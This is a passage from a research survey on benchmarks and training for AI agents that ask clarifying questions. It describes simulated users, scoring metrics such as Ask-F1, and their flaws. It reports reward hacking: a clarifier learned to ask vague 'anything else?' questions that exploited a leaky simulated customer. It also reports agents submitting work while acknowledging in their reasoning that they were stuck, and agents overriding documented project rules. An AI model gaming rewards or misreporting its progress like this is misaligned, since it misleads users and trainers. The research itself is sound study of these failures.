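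The agent that always asks completes the most requests, so it would rank first on a benchmark that counted only completions. The agent that seldom asks ranks first on success per question, although it fails to ask eight of the ten necessary questions. An ideal agent would ask exactly those ten questions and complete five extra requests, which would also give it a score of 0.50. Success per question measures how useful an agent's questions are on average, but an agent can score well by asking hardly any.

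The choice between the other two agents depends on *c* from the earlier inequality, the value placed on the user's time in answering a question. If *c* is a tenth of the value of a completed request, the agent that always asks and the selective agent are equally good. If *c* is higher, the selective agent is better.

### Gaps that appear during the work

A reader could spot each gap in the shop's list from the request alone, but often a gap appears only once the work has begun, as when the agent opens the shop's database and finds two date columns. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on such gaps. People inserted three to five gaps into each of 150 coding tasks and 150 database-query tasks. One query task requires a count of "quick pit stops" without a definition of "quick". Others contain contradictory instructions, so the agent must find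 out which one to follow.

Detecting the gaps depends on exploring the database. When the researchers removed the tools for inspecting it, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 11% of the gaps instead of 61%. A test of only the agent's first response would have missed most of the gaps it could detect.

The agents could put a question to a tool that simulated a human colleague. A separate language model compared the question with the list of gaps, and returned either the missing information or the words "irrelevant question". The researchers then calculated two proportions. *Recall* is the share of gaps that the agent asked about, so missed questions lower it. *Precision* is the share of its questions that concerned a listed gap, so unneeded questions lower it. Their main score, Ask-F1, is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that stays low if either one is low:

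Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the shop, the agent that seldom asks has 100% precision and 20% recall, for an Ask-F1 of 33%. The agent that always asks has 50% precision and 100% recall, for an Ask-F1 of 67%. The selective agent has 80% precision and 80% recall, for an Ask-F1 of 80%. Ask-F1 therefore ranks the selective agent highest, no matter how much this particular user minds being asked.

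The researchers gave each agent three attempts at a task and counted the task as passed if any attempt succeeded. They kept only tasks that their reference models passed at most 5% of the time without asking.

| Model | Passed with full information | Passed when able to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Database queries* | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% | 22% |
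| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% | 32% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% | 58% |
| *Coding* | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67% | 2% | 24% | 57% | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% | 30% |

The pass rates fall so far partly because an agent has to close every gap in a task to pass it. If an agent found each of four gaps 60% of the time, independently, it would find all four in only 13% of attempts. On the coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate but the lowest Ask-F1, because it asked many off-target questions, which lower Ask-F1 but not the pass rate. Either score alone could therefore mislead a tester about which agent was better.

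Trinh and colleagues chose tasks on which guessing almost never works, so *p* is close to 0 and a question is nearly always worth asking. The results show how badly agents do when they must ask, but they are weaker evidence about everyday requests, where a guess may be good enough. Precision may also be too low, since a sensible question about something not on the list counts as irrelevant. OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since the test.

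The researchers also used the score to train Qwen3 32B, an open model. The model received 0.3 points for each question that addressed a listed gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of an episode, they added the share of gaps the model had found. After training on 120 tasks, the model had better precision and recall on 30 new tasks and passed more of them. Training on database queries also helped on coding, and vice versa. With so few test tasks, the size of these gains is uncertain.

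### Checking that the missing detail matters

When a tester deletes part of a request, the result may still be perfectly clear. For example, removing the age range from "find all users aged 18 to 34" leaves "find all users", which an agent has no reason to question. In other cases, any competent agent would fill in the missing detail correctly. Counting the lack of a question as an error in either case would penalise agents for good judgement.

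*LHAW* deals with this by running agents on each shortened request several times before using it. If every attempt fails, the request is *outcome-critical*. If some attempts succeed and the results vary, it is *divergent*, and if the agents reliably succeed, it is *benign*. *LHAW* discards requests that the deletion turned into new, valid tasks. Of 233 shortened requests made from simulated office work, 146 were outcome-critical, 54 were divergent, 15 were benign and 18 had become new tasks. These labels depend on the agents used, so a request that is outcome-critical for one model may be benign for a stronger one.

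The final collection has 285 shortened requests covering office work, coding and tasks that require several outside tools. The agents could question a simulated user, who answered only about the deleted details and otherwise told them to use their best judgement. The researchers reported the success rate, the share of runs in which the agent asked a question, and the gain in success per question.

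On the outside-tool tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 73%. Having a user raised the success rate of both by 32 points, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained more than twice as much per question. On the coding tasks, the agent that asked more often did better. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs, and having a user raised its success rate from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and stayed at 79%, which was the highest rate without a user. Gemini 3 Flash never asked a question, yet its success rate differed by one point with and without a user, so differences of that size are noise.

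The researchers also had a language model look for faults in every run that contained a question. Among those runs, it found unnecessary questions in 38% of GPT-5.2's and 8% of Gemini 3 Flash's, and too few questions in 21% and 31%. These figures leave out runs with no questions, where under-asking does most of its harm. Gemini 3 Flash asked no questions in half of its runs on the outside-tool tasks.

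Replacing a detail with vague wording, such as "the file", often led agents to make confident but wrong assumptions, while removing the detail completely sometimes made it more obvious that something was missing. "The report" in the shop's request may be similarly vague if the shop has more than one.

### Counting the turns

An agent also uses up the user's attention when it spreads its questions over many messages. Li, Wu and Chang (2026) measured this in *ClarEval* on 750 small programming problems. They made each problem ambiguous in three ways, by removing the goal, removing a technical condition or replacing a precise term with a vague one. A fixed script played the user, so every agent got the same answer to the same kind of question.

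*Key question coverage* is the share of essential points, marked by human experts, that the agent's questions touched on. *Missing premises recall* is the share of the removed conditions that the agent recovered by the end of the conversation. *Average turns to clarify* is the average turn at which the agent recovered those conditions. If an agent learns the sort order in turn 1 and the data type in turn 3, its average is 2.

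Li and colleagues tested eleven agents. GPT5-Coder recovered 95% of the missing conditions in an average of 1.5 turns. Claude Opus 4.1 recovered 93% in 1.9 turns, but it covered 75% of the key questions, compared with 53% for GPT5-Coder. Qwen2.5-Coder recovered 64% in 2.4 turns. GPT5-Coder tended to put several questions into one message, while Qwen2.5-Coder asked one at a time and identified the next only after getting an answer.

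The turn count leaves out every condition that the agent never recovered, so an agent that asks one easy question and gives up will look efficient. Aider-GPT5, a code-editing program that runs on GPT-5, averaged 1.6 turns, nearly as good as GPT5-Coder, but it recovered only 40% of the conditions. The researchers therefore added a combined score that gives a condition 1 if the agent recovered it in the first turn, 0.63 if it did so in the second, and 0 if it never did. GPT5-Coder scored 0.72 and Aider-GPT5 scored 0.29.

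ClarEval, however, does not test whether an agent avoids unnecessary questions, because all its problems are ambiguous and its instructions encourage the agents to ask. A pointless question lowers the score only if it delays a useful one. The problems are also self-contained, with no project to search. Under these conditions, the researchers found that GPT-4o solved 89% of the clarified problems and 9% of the ambiguous ones, which shows how much the missing details mattered. Its lowest rate, about 7%, was on ambiguous problems with a vague term.

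### When the user doesn't know either

Each test so far has had a simulated user who knows the answer, but real users often discover what they need only as the work goes on. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, sampled 100 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between people and coding agents. The sessions averaged 17 user messages. In 56% of the sessions, the first instruction left out requirements that later proved necessary.

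Human annotators then judged that the agent could have inferred 52% of the useful requirements users added later in those sessions. It could have done so from already available information such as the state of the project, earlier results and error messages. Some of that information appeared only during the session, so the agent could have inferred fewer of them at the outset. The other 48% are better candidates for a question, although users can't state a requirement they haven't thought of yet.

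TiGanEval is a benchmark built around requirements that the user doesn't know about. In one example, payments keep timing out and the user asks for a module that retries them. The payment records show that the shop had usually charged the customer already and had lost only the confirmation. An agent that follows the request will charge those customers twice. If the agent asked "Should I retry the payment?", the user would say yes, because the user hasn't read the records either.

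TiGanEval has 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks, each with five requirements that the agent can discover from the project. The agent can also ask a simulated user questions, but the user's understanding is incomplete and sometimes mistaken. The agent may submit its work up to four times. After a failed submission, the user complains about a concrete consequence, such as a duplicate charge.

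The eight frontier models in the study had first-submission success rates 53 to 67 percentage points lower with the partial instruction than with the full one. GPT-5.6-Sol fell from 64% to 11%, and Kimi K3 from 75% to 22%. After four submissions, GPT-5.6-Sol reached 30% and Kimi K3 reached 59%. Success means meeting all five requirements, which exaggerates the drop somewhat. Kimi K3 still met 69% of the individual requirements on its first submission, compared with 92% when it had the full instruction.

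Liu and colleagues also examined 100 failed runs from the twelve models they tested, which included small ones. In 25 runs, the agent had replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own. In another 21, a test the agent ran had printed the error, but the agent never fixed it. Asking more questions would not have prevented most of these failures. A separate planning phase didn't help much either. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did slightly worse with a planning phase, often because they stopped exploring too early and wrote the plan.

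A gap in the request is therefore not enough to label a question as necessary. The tester also has to record where the answer is. If the heading "Payments received" stands above the shop's table, an agent that reads it and uses the payment date has done well, but it would lose marks if the test required a question. The difference between the full and hidden conditions has the same weakness, because part of it comes from details the agent should have found itself.

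### Ability to ask and inclination to ask

An agent can score poorly on these tests because it can't tell what is missing or because it can tell but doesn't ask. Qwen 3 Coder is the clearest case of the second problem in the experiment by Vijayvargiya and colleagues. It never asked when asking was optional, but it got more information from the user than any other model when it had to ask, so its low score on the optional test reflected a habit of not asking.

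Claude Opus 4.6 showed a milder version in tests by Trinh and colleagues, who used a language model to sort the agents' failures into categories. In 45% of the failures classed as alignment problems, Claude acknowledged in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

In *Ask or Assume*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) divided the work between two agents. One watches the record of the work for missing information, and the other reads and edits the code. On a version of SWE-bench Verified with shortened issues, the pair resolved 69.4% of the tasks, compared with 61.2% for a single agent working alone. The pair asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones. The result suggests that a single agent overlooks missing information while coding that the same kind of model can detect when that is its only job. Since the extra agent also adds computation, the 8-point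 gain may not come entirely from better questions.

A later comparison was less favourable to this approach. *CONTRA* (2026) tested several ways of prompting agents to ask, on a different benchmark and with a limit of five questions, using agents built on GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It reports that both simple prompting and the method of Edwards and Schuster often missed necessary questions. Its own method, which collects many possible questions and then discards the unhelpful ones, performed best with all four models. The comparison comes from the same paper as the winning method, so it needs independent confirmation, but it suggests that a dedicated watcher doesn't solve the problem of detecting when a question is needed.

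An agent's inclination to ask, by contrast, changes with a sentence or two in the prompt. *LHAW* tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with two descriptions of the user. When told that the user was sitting beside it and waiting to answer, the model asked 266 questions, and the answers raised its average score for partial progress by 25.6 points. When told that the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure, it asked 124 questions, and the answers raised its score by 16.7 points. The 142 additional questions therefore added about nine points. Whether that gain justifies the interruptions depends on the user. A tester who reports how often an agent asks should also report how the prompt described the user's availability.

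### Questions in everyday use

Product data can show how often agents ask outside tests. Anthropic found, for example, that Claude Code stops to ask on complex tasks more often than people interrupt it. Secondary accounts of the study also quote the figure "twice as often", but they differ on whether it compares Claude's questions with people's interruptions or with its own questions on simple tasks, so the direction of the finding is safer to rely on than the size.

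The finding can't show whether the questions were necessary. Suppose a session log contains the question "Order date or payment date?" and the reply "payment date". The log doesn't show whether the agent would have picked the payment date anyway, or whether a heading in the project gave the answer. If the agent guesses wrong without asking, the log may look normal because the accountant doesn't notice the wrong total until a month later.

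Interruptions are also a poor baseline for judging how often an agent asks questions. People interrupt an agent only if they are watching it, so the ratio of questions to interruptions can rise because the agent asks more or because its users have stopped watching. Simple and complex tasks also differ in ways other than complexity. People who hand over complex tasks may be more experienced, and may write fuller requests or leave more to the agent. A count of pauses that includes requests for approval mixes clarifying questions with confirmation requests.

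Annotating whole sessions, as Liu and colleagues did, recovers part of the missing information, because later messages reveal some of what the user wanted. It still misses any requirement that the user never mentioned. A company could also rerun a sample of its own sessions from the point where the agent asked, withhold the answer, and see how often the agent still reaches the same result. That would estimate *p*, the chance that a guess succeeds, for questions that real users had to answer.

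## Building a simulated user who can answer

Training an agent to ask takes thousands of answered questions, so developers usually have a language model or a program play the user. Flaws in this simulated user matter more in training than in testing. If it gives too much away during a test, the agent's score is too high. In training, the same flaw shapes the agent's habits, because reinforcement learning makes the agent more likely to ask any kind of question that earns reward.

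### From a complete request to an incomplete one

The builder starts with a task that has a complete request and a way to check the result. The simulated user needs the complete request to answer the agent's questions correctly. For the shop, that request might be "Add a date filter to the report. Use the payment date, and leave refunded orders out of the total." Tests compare the March total with the correct one.

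The next step is to remove details from the request. In *IntentRL*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to question users before a long research task begins. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite each detailed research request as a broader one and list whatever it had dropped, phrased as the user's own wishes. For example, a request for information on the ten strongest insurance companies lost the instruction to compare their financing, credibility, five-year growth and dividends. The list then serves as what the user knows but hasn't said.

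A language model asked to remove a detail from a request may leave it in the text in other words, or remove one that makes no difference. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) introduces Drift-Bench++, a benchmark that checks for both faults. It turns each task into a list of conditions, such as a product's attributes and the highest acceptable price. After a language model has written a faulty request, two others separately compare it with the list and state what changed. The request is kept only if both name the same change. A program then checks that no withheld value appears in the text. Finally, the task's checker works out the correct result twice, once from the true conditions and once from those the faulty request expresses. Removing a requirement must change the set of acceptable results, while a wordy or roundabout request must leave it unchanged.

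In the shop example, the last check would filter the test data by order date and then by payment date. If every customer in the test database had paid on the day of the order, both filters would give the same March total and pass the tests. The developer would have to add an order placed in February and paid for in March for the choice of date to change the total.

This check doesn't show whether the agent could have found the date itself. The heading "Payments received" would still reveal it. *LHAW*'s method of running agents on the shortened request catches that problem, because the agents would keep succeeding without asking. The two checks catch different faults, so a careful builder would use both.

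The simulated user then receives the complete version, limited to what a real user would know. The shop's employee knows about the payment date and the refunds, but not which file draws the report or what the tests contain. If the simulated user knows file locations, the agent may ask for them instead of searching, as some of the models tested by Vijayvargiya and colleagues did. The simulated user also needs instructions for questions that the complete version doesn't answer. Without them, the language model playing the user may invent a preference, and an agent that follows it will fail the tests.

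The last step is to set the rules for what the user may reveal. Suppose the agent reads the project, finds two date columns and asks, "Should the filter use the order date or the payment date?" The user replies, "The payment date, please." When the agent asks which file draws the report, the user doesn't know, so the agent searches for it. Before finishing, the agent asks whether there is anything else, and the user says, "No, that's all." Nobody has mentioned refunds, and the agent will fail the test unless it notices refunded orders in the database and asks about them. The user's last reply is realistic, even if it seems unhelpful, because an employee who believed the request was complete would say the same.

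### How each kind of user leaks the answer

Developers have tried several ways of deciding what the simulated user reveals. An oracle has the complete version of the request and answers any question, while a strict user answers only specific ones. Luo and colleagues combined fixed rules with a language model. The invented replies below show how each might respond in the shop.

| Agent's message | Oracle | Strict user | Rules and a language model |
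|---|---|---|---|
| "Should the filter use the order date or the payment date?" | "The payment date. And leave out refunded orders." | "The payment date." | "The payment date, with refunded orders left out." |
| The same question again | "The payment date." | "The payment date, as I said." | "You've already asked me that." |
| "Is there anything else I should know?" | "Yes, leave out refunded orders." | "No, that's all." | "That isn't important to me." |
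| "Which file draws the report?" | Names the file, if the complete version includes it | "I don't remember." | "That isn't important to me." |

An oracle built on a helpful language model can leak details the agent didn't ask for. It may answer any message, even one with no real content, with the rest of the information it was given. The agent then gets the missing details without having worked out that they were missing.

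A strict user prevents this, but it relies on a language model to judge whether a question is specific. An agent could also get around it with a very long specific question, such as "Should I use the payment date, leave out refunds, include tax and round to the nearest euro?" Each part is specific, so a strict user would probably answer them all. Real users would find such a message tiresome, but a rule against vague questions doesn't discourage it.

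The simulated user in *IntentRL* screens each of the agent's questions before answering. A small model converts sentences into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar when the sentences have similar meanings. The program then scores how alike two sentences are, with 1 as the maximum. A question that scores above 0.92 against the conversation so far counts as a repetition, and one that scores below 0.8 against the user's hidden wishes counts as irrelevant. Only questions that pass both checks reach the language model, Gemini 3 Pro, which identifies which wish the question concerns and answers in a natural style. Each conversation has nine rounds.

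These rules stop an agent from getting answers to empty questions. An agent trained only on pre-written dialogues tended to repeat itself in later turns, even after the user objected. When Luo and colleagues added conversations between the agent and the simulated user to the training data, the average quality score of the research reports rose from 42.9 to 43.7, and more of the agent's questions matched the hidden wishes.

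The simulated user can still reveal more than the agent asked for, because the prompt tells the language model to include every detail of the matching wish. For the insurance request, a question about dividends could also return the instructions on financing, credibility and growth. In the shop, a question about the date would also reveal the refund rule if both were in the same entry, as they are in the table. A builder can avoid this by giving each detail its own entry.

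When the user calls a question unimportant, the agent also learns that the subject isn't on the hidden list, and it can try other subjects until one succeeds. The thresholds can misjudge even a good question, because they measure similarity of wording and topic. For example, "What should the first date be?" and "What should the last date be?" are nearly the same sentence, but answering one doesn't answer the other.

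The most serious leak comes from the list itself, because Luo and colleagues derived some of the wishes from the criteria that a judge later used to score the reports. By asking questions, the agent could learn part of the marking scheme, so the gains in report quality may overstate how much clarification would help a real reader. The agent also improved reports on a separate benchmark with its own user profiles, raising the personalization score with Qwen's research agent from 5.73 to 6.17, which suggests that learning the marking scheme doesn't explain the whole effect.

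In Drift-Bench++, a program keeps track of what the user has said and selects the information to release. The language model only identifies which requirement the question concerns and puts the selected information into words, so its tendency to be helpful can't lead it to release anything extra. The model can still match a vague question to a requirement too generously. Chen and colleagues' list of prepared questions and answers works on a similar principle.

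A builder can check the simulated user for leaks before training. One simple test is to run an agent that always asks, "Is there anything else I should know?", and then does the work. If it completes more tasks than an agent that guesses, the user is revealing details that the agent didn't specifically ask about. A second test could use an agent that always asks the user to repeat all the requirements.

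### The agent that learned to ask "anything else?"

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens when such a leak goes unnoticed. The team trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, as a "clarifier" to work alongside a customer-service agent. After each of the agent's tool calls, the clarifier decided whether to ask the customer a question. They used τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, where a language model plays the customer.

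The reward for a question was its **information gain**, or how much the customer's reply raised the probability the clarifier assigned to the customer's true goal. This seems right, since it rewards questions that bring out missing facts and not small talk.

The standard prompt for the simulated customer, however, instructed it to reveal information gradually, one message at a time. In preliminary experiments, the customer responded to questions such as "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" by revealing the next piece of its hidden goal. This raised the probability of the true goal, so the vague question earned a high reward. Such questions worked at any point in any conversation, and the clarifier soon asked little else. Its training reward was high, but the questions failed on harder tasks that required a particular detail, and the conversations became repetitive.

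The reward was accurate in the sense that the vague questions did produce information. The problem was that the simulated customer had a list of things it had not yet said, which a real customer doesn't have. A customer who forgot to mention a gift card doesn't know that the agent needs it, and will answer "No, that's everything" in good faith. In the earlier inequality, *a*, the chance that the user supplies the missing information, was close to 1 for a vague question in training and would be much lower with a real customer.

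Deng and colleagues fixed this by writing a stricter prompt for training. They instructed the customer to answer vague or generic questions with "No, that's all" or "Just do what I asked", or to ask the agent to be more specific. If the clarifier sent placeholder text from its own instructions instead of a question, as it presumably had in earlier runs, the customer was to reply, "Who are you talking to?"

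The clarifier was trained on 500 retail conversations and tested on 115 other retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The results below are for a Qwen3-8B agent, averaged over the two areas.

| Condition | Tasks completed | Clarifier's questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| No clarifier | 15.4% | 0 |
| Untrained clarifier | 14.9% | 4.2 |
| Clarifier trained with the strict customer | 17.8% | 1.3 |
| Customer states everything at the start | 18.0% | 0 |

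The trained clarifier asked fewer questions than the untrained one, and the agent completed slightly more tasks. The last row shows that this agent failed 82% of the tasks even with complete information, so the missing details lowered its completion rate by only 2.6 points. This limits what the experiment can show. Across this agent and four others, the share of tasks completed rose with the trained clarifier from 22.8% to 24.2% in retail and from 24.5% to 29.9% in the airline tasks. There were only 50 airline tasks, so each one counts for two points.

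The evidence is weaker for the remedy than for the clarifier as a whole. The paper describes the vague-question failure but gives no success rates for a clarifier trained with the cooperative customer. It also switches back to the cooperative customer for testing. This keeps the scores comparable with other work on τ-bench, but it doesn't show whether the clarifier learned to manage without "anything else?", because the cooperative customer responds well to that question. Repeating the test with the strict customer would have been more informative.

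### Customers whose replies get lost

A strict simulated user still answers a good question clearly and completely, but people often answer only half of it. One remedy is to train the agent with simulated users who communicate badly. Bao and colleagues tested this on the retail tasks of τ²-bench and the booking tasks of ToolWOZ.

The study first needed a way to make the simulated user worse without changing anything else. A prompt that asks for vagueness may also change what the user wants or knows, and using a smaller language model as the customer has similar problems. In an early trial, some agents trained with a customer played by gpt-oss-20b and others with one played by the larger gpt-oss-120b. After four passes through the training tasks, each agent did better with the customer it had trained with, by 3.9 and 8.8 points. After eight passes, the pattern had disappeared. The differences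 were within the noise, so simulator size was not a reliable way to rank users.

The researchers therefore left the simulated customer unchanged and damaged its replies before they reached the agent. They split each reply into sentences and, with a fixed probability, replaced each sentence with the marker for inaudible speech. In their example, a customer asks to return a water bottle, gives the order number and asks for the refund to go to the original credit card. The agent receives both requests, with the marker in place of the sentence giving the order number. The customer's opening message always arrives intact. The simulated customer sees its own words undamaged, so, like a person on a bad phone line, it doesn't know what the agent missed.

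They trained Qwen3.5-4B by standard GRPO with 0%, 20% or 40% of sentences hidden. They also tried a mixture of the three levels and a schedule that rose from 0% to 40% during training. They then tested every agent with every kind of customer. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| Sentences hidden in training | τ²-bench, none hidden | τ²-bench, 20% hidden | τ²-bench, 40% hidden | ToolWOZ, none hidden | ToolWOZ, 20% hidden | ToolWOZ, 40% hidden |
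|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.7 | 40.5 | 32.0 | 77.3 | 72.6 | 69.0 |
| None | 53.9 | 51.0 | 41.2 | 85.5 | 80.5 | 74.6 |
| 20% | 45.1 | 39.2 | 40.2 | 84.0 | 82.4 | 77.1 |
| 40% | 47.1 | 42.2 | 39.2 | 85.9 | 80.5 | 74.8 |
| Mixture | 51.0 | 44.1 | 43.1 | 86.1 | 82.7 | 77.8 |
| Rising from 0 to 40% | 52.9 | 44.1 | 42.2 | 86.5 | 80.1 | 75.4 |

Every agent scored lower when sentences were missing from the customer's replies. With 40% of sentences missing, the agent trained on undamaged replies dropped 12.7 points on τ²-bench and 10.9 on ToolWOZ. At the same 40%, the best agent trained on damaged replies scored only 1.9 points higher on τ²-bench and 3.2 higher on ToolWOZ than the agent trained on undamaged ones. Three training runs of a single configuration differed by up to 6.1 points, so neither gain is distinguishable from chance.

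Noise on that scale could also hide a modest benefit, but on τ²-bench the evidence leans towards harm. Agents trained at a fixed level of damage did worse than the agent trained on a clear customer in 22 of 24 comparisons made at several stages of training, by 7.2 points on average. The comparisons reuse the same 34 tasks and the same few training runs, so they are weaker evidence than 24 independent results would be. Results for the smaller Qwen3.5-2B were less consistent. On τ²-bench with 40% hidden, its damaged-reply version scored 38.9%, against 33.3% for the version trained with a clear customer, a difference that is again within the noise.

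Agents trained on damaged replies also made the customer talk more. Even when every sentence arrived, customers spoke 28.7 sentences per conversation with the agent trained at 40%, compared with 19.1 with the agent trained with a clear customer. The conversations had no more turns. A completion reward doesn't measure this extra effort, which a real customer would notice.

### Asking more often, and asking once

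Encouraging the agent to ask for lost information did not measurably improve its success on ToolWOZ. Bao and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt warning that the customer's reply might be incomplete and telling the agent to ask for a repeat before acting. The agent then asked five times as often after a damaged reply. With 40% of sentences hidden, the success rate rose by 1.9 points for the untrained agent and fell by 1.2 points for the agent trained with a clear customer, but both changes were within the noise.

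To test whether asking a question would have helped, the researchers restarted 150 ToolWOZ dialogues from the point where a sentence was lost. In one condition they made the agent ask once at that point, and in another they made it ask every time a sentence went missing. They ran each dialogue four times under each condition.

| What the researchers changed | Gain in reward | Share of the loss recovered |
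|---|---|---|
| Restored the customer's words | 11.0 points | 100% |
| Made the agent ask once for a repeat, at that point | 4.5 points | 41% |
| Told the agent which booking fields were missing | 1.5 points | 14% |
| Made the agent ask whenever a sentence went missing | 1.3 points | 12% |

One question at the right moment recovered more than three times as much as asking every time. The inequality suggests why. Many of the lost sentences contained nothing the agent needed, so *s* − *p* was zero for questions about them, but each question still used one of a limited number of turns. The researchers timed the single question using their record of what had gone missing. An agent has no such record, so 41% shows what good timing could achieve, and the trained agents fell far short of it.

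On the 105 correctly labelled dialogues, the 41% falls to 25%. In the 39 where no required booking detail was missing, the loss was smaller, and asking once recovered 94% of it (7.2 of 7.7 points). This may be because the customer's missing words were search preferences, such as a part of town, which the agent could use as soon as it heard them. The explanation is tentative, because the groups are small and nobody planned the comparison in advance.

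These experiments differ slightly from the shop's problem. The customer did state the missing information, and the inaudible marker showed the agent exactly where it had gone missing. Someone who writes "add a date filter to the report" leaves no marker. Bao and colleagues say they did not test silent omissions, which an agent would probably find harder to notice. The result is also specific to standard GRPO, since training with damaged replies did help on ToolWOZ after the researchers switched to a method that credits each turn separately.

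### How far simulated users stand in for people

The customer in these tests remains polite and focused even when words are missing from its messages. In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, Shim, Song and colleagues (2025) built customers who behave worse, using four kinds of behaviour taken from marketing research and real conversations with chatbots. Their customers ask for services the agent can't provide, wander off the subject, lose patience or send incomplete messages, which might be very brief ("Book train, 2") or cut off in the middle ("I want to res").

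A second program tracks which facts the customer has passed on. If a message breaks off early, the program marks the missing part as unsent, so the customer supplies it later. The researchers also had a language model check each finished conversation, and reran any in which the customer had left out something essential. A failure in their results therefore means the agent had the information and still went wrong, which makes the causes easier to study. These safeguards also make the simulated customers more reliable than real ones, who may give up and leave.

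Shim and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-235B, on booking tasks and on τ-bench, and report that success dropped significantly with difficult customers. Small models trained only with cooperative customers improved much less with difficult customers than with cooperative ones. Newer models may cope better, but the training result applies to anyone who trains an agent with a single cooperative simulator.

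People also change their minds, sometimes because of the question itself. The shop's employee might hear "order date or payment date?" and realise that the accountant needs a separate total for each. In Drift-Bench++, a question can prompt the simulated user to revise the goal without fully stating the change, so the agent has to ask again to learn the rest. The user also has limited patience. Each question uses some of it, a rejected solution uses more, and when too little remains, the agent must finish with what it knows. To avoid penalising agents for asking, the benchmark fixes in advance the number of opportunities for the user to change the goal, and a change prompted by a question uses up one of them.

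Zhang and colleagues found that more capable interaction consistently helped agents in this setting, but the agents still did far worse than they could have with perfect information. They also compared their design with sessions from a deployed agent platform, and report that the failures they model are common there and have real consequences. The platform is anonymous, so outsiders can't repeat the check. Such a comparison can confirm that people miscommunicate in the ways the benchmark assumes, but it is weaker evidence of whether a simulated user reacts to a particular question as a person would.

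*Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites work showing that simulated people vary too little from one another, have different biases from real people, and sometimes perform better than people can. One study it cites found that simulated users consistently diverged from real users in tasks where they stood in for them.

A stronger language model doesn't necessarily make a better simulated user. On two tests of how well a model imitates users, GPT-5.4 scored 0.54 and 0.58, where higher means closer to human behaviour by the test's own measure. Sun and colleagues trained the much smaller Qwen3-8B with written criticism of its performances as well as scores, and its results on the two tests rose from 0.55 and 0.47 to 0.71 and 0.93. Models trained to be helpful assistants may be poorly suited to playing someone who is vague, hurried or mistaken.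 However, the tests measure resemblance to human behaviour, and an agent trained with a more lifelike simulated user might not serve people any better.

These differences predictably affect how an agent learns to ask. A simulated user who replies at once, knows every answer and never gets annoyed makes *a* close to 1 and *c* close to 0, which encourages over-asking. A user who volunteers information makes vague questions more successful. If all the users are much alike, the agent can learn phrases that work on only one language model. A developer can limit this last problem by testing with a simulator that the agent never met in training, preferably one built on a different model and prompt. But simulators may share the same faults, and the training experiments by Luo, Deng, Bao and their colleagues all used simulated users for testing as well. Even a small trial with a few dozen real users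 could expose a habit like asking "anything else?" within a day.

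## Rewarding the outcome after the user has answered

Even with a user in the episode, a trainer has to choose what to reward. In preference training, an annotator usually reads the conversation so far and ranks several candidates for the assistant's next message. Suppose the candidates for the shop's request are "I've added a filter by order date" and "Should the filter use the order date or the payment date?" The first looks like finished work, while the second looks incomplete, and the annotator never sees the correct filter that would have followed the question.

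Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, speculate that this procedure explains why language models so often answer an ambiguous request by assuming one meaning. Their remedy, which they call double-turn preferences, extends the conversation by one exchange and ranks the first message by the result.

### Labels from one more exchange

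The method needs requests for which different people expect different answers. For each request, it works as follows:

1. Treat each accepted answer as a separate user who has that answer in mind.
2. Sample several clarifying questions and one direct answer from the model.
3. Have each simulated user reply to each question, and have the model give that user a final answer.
4. Score a question by the share of users who end up with the answer they expected. Score the direct answer by the share of users it satisfies as it stands.
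5. Rank the candidates, placing the direct answer first in a tie, and train the model on pairs drawn from the ranking.

Suppose any of three employees could have sent the shop's request. The accountant and the bookkeeper would mean the payment date, and the sales manager would mean the order date. The model guesses the payment date when it has no other information.

| First reply | Accountant | Bookkeeper | Sales manager | Score |
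|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builds the payment-date filter | Satisfied | Satisfied | Not satisfied | 2/3 |
| "Order date or payment date?" | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied | 3/3 |
| "What colour should the filter be?" | Satisfied | Satisfied | Not satisfied | 2/3 |

The question about dates ranks first. The question about colour ties with the guess, so the tie-break ranks it below the guess. In the earlier inequality, the direct answer's score estimates *p* and the useful question's score estimates *s*, so the labels favour asking whenever *s* exceeds *p*. The tie-break acts like a tiny *c*. It rules out useless questions, but a question that helped only one user in a hundred would still rank above the direct answer.

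Zhang and colleagues tested the method on short factual questions, all real Google queries that several annotators had answered. The test set, from a collection called AmbigQA, has 1,960 questions, of which 1,172 are ambiguous and have an average of 3.7 accepted answers each. GPT-4 simulated the users during testing, while a separately trained model did so during training, partly to keep the system from adapting to the quirks of one simulator. The score is again an F1, here comparing the system's answers with those the users expected.

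| How the system responds | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.4 | 24.7 | 21.4 |
| Always asks, after imitating example questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, plus single-turn preferences | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
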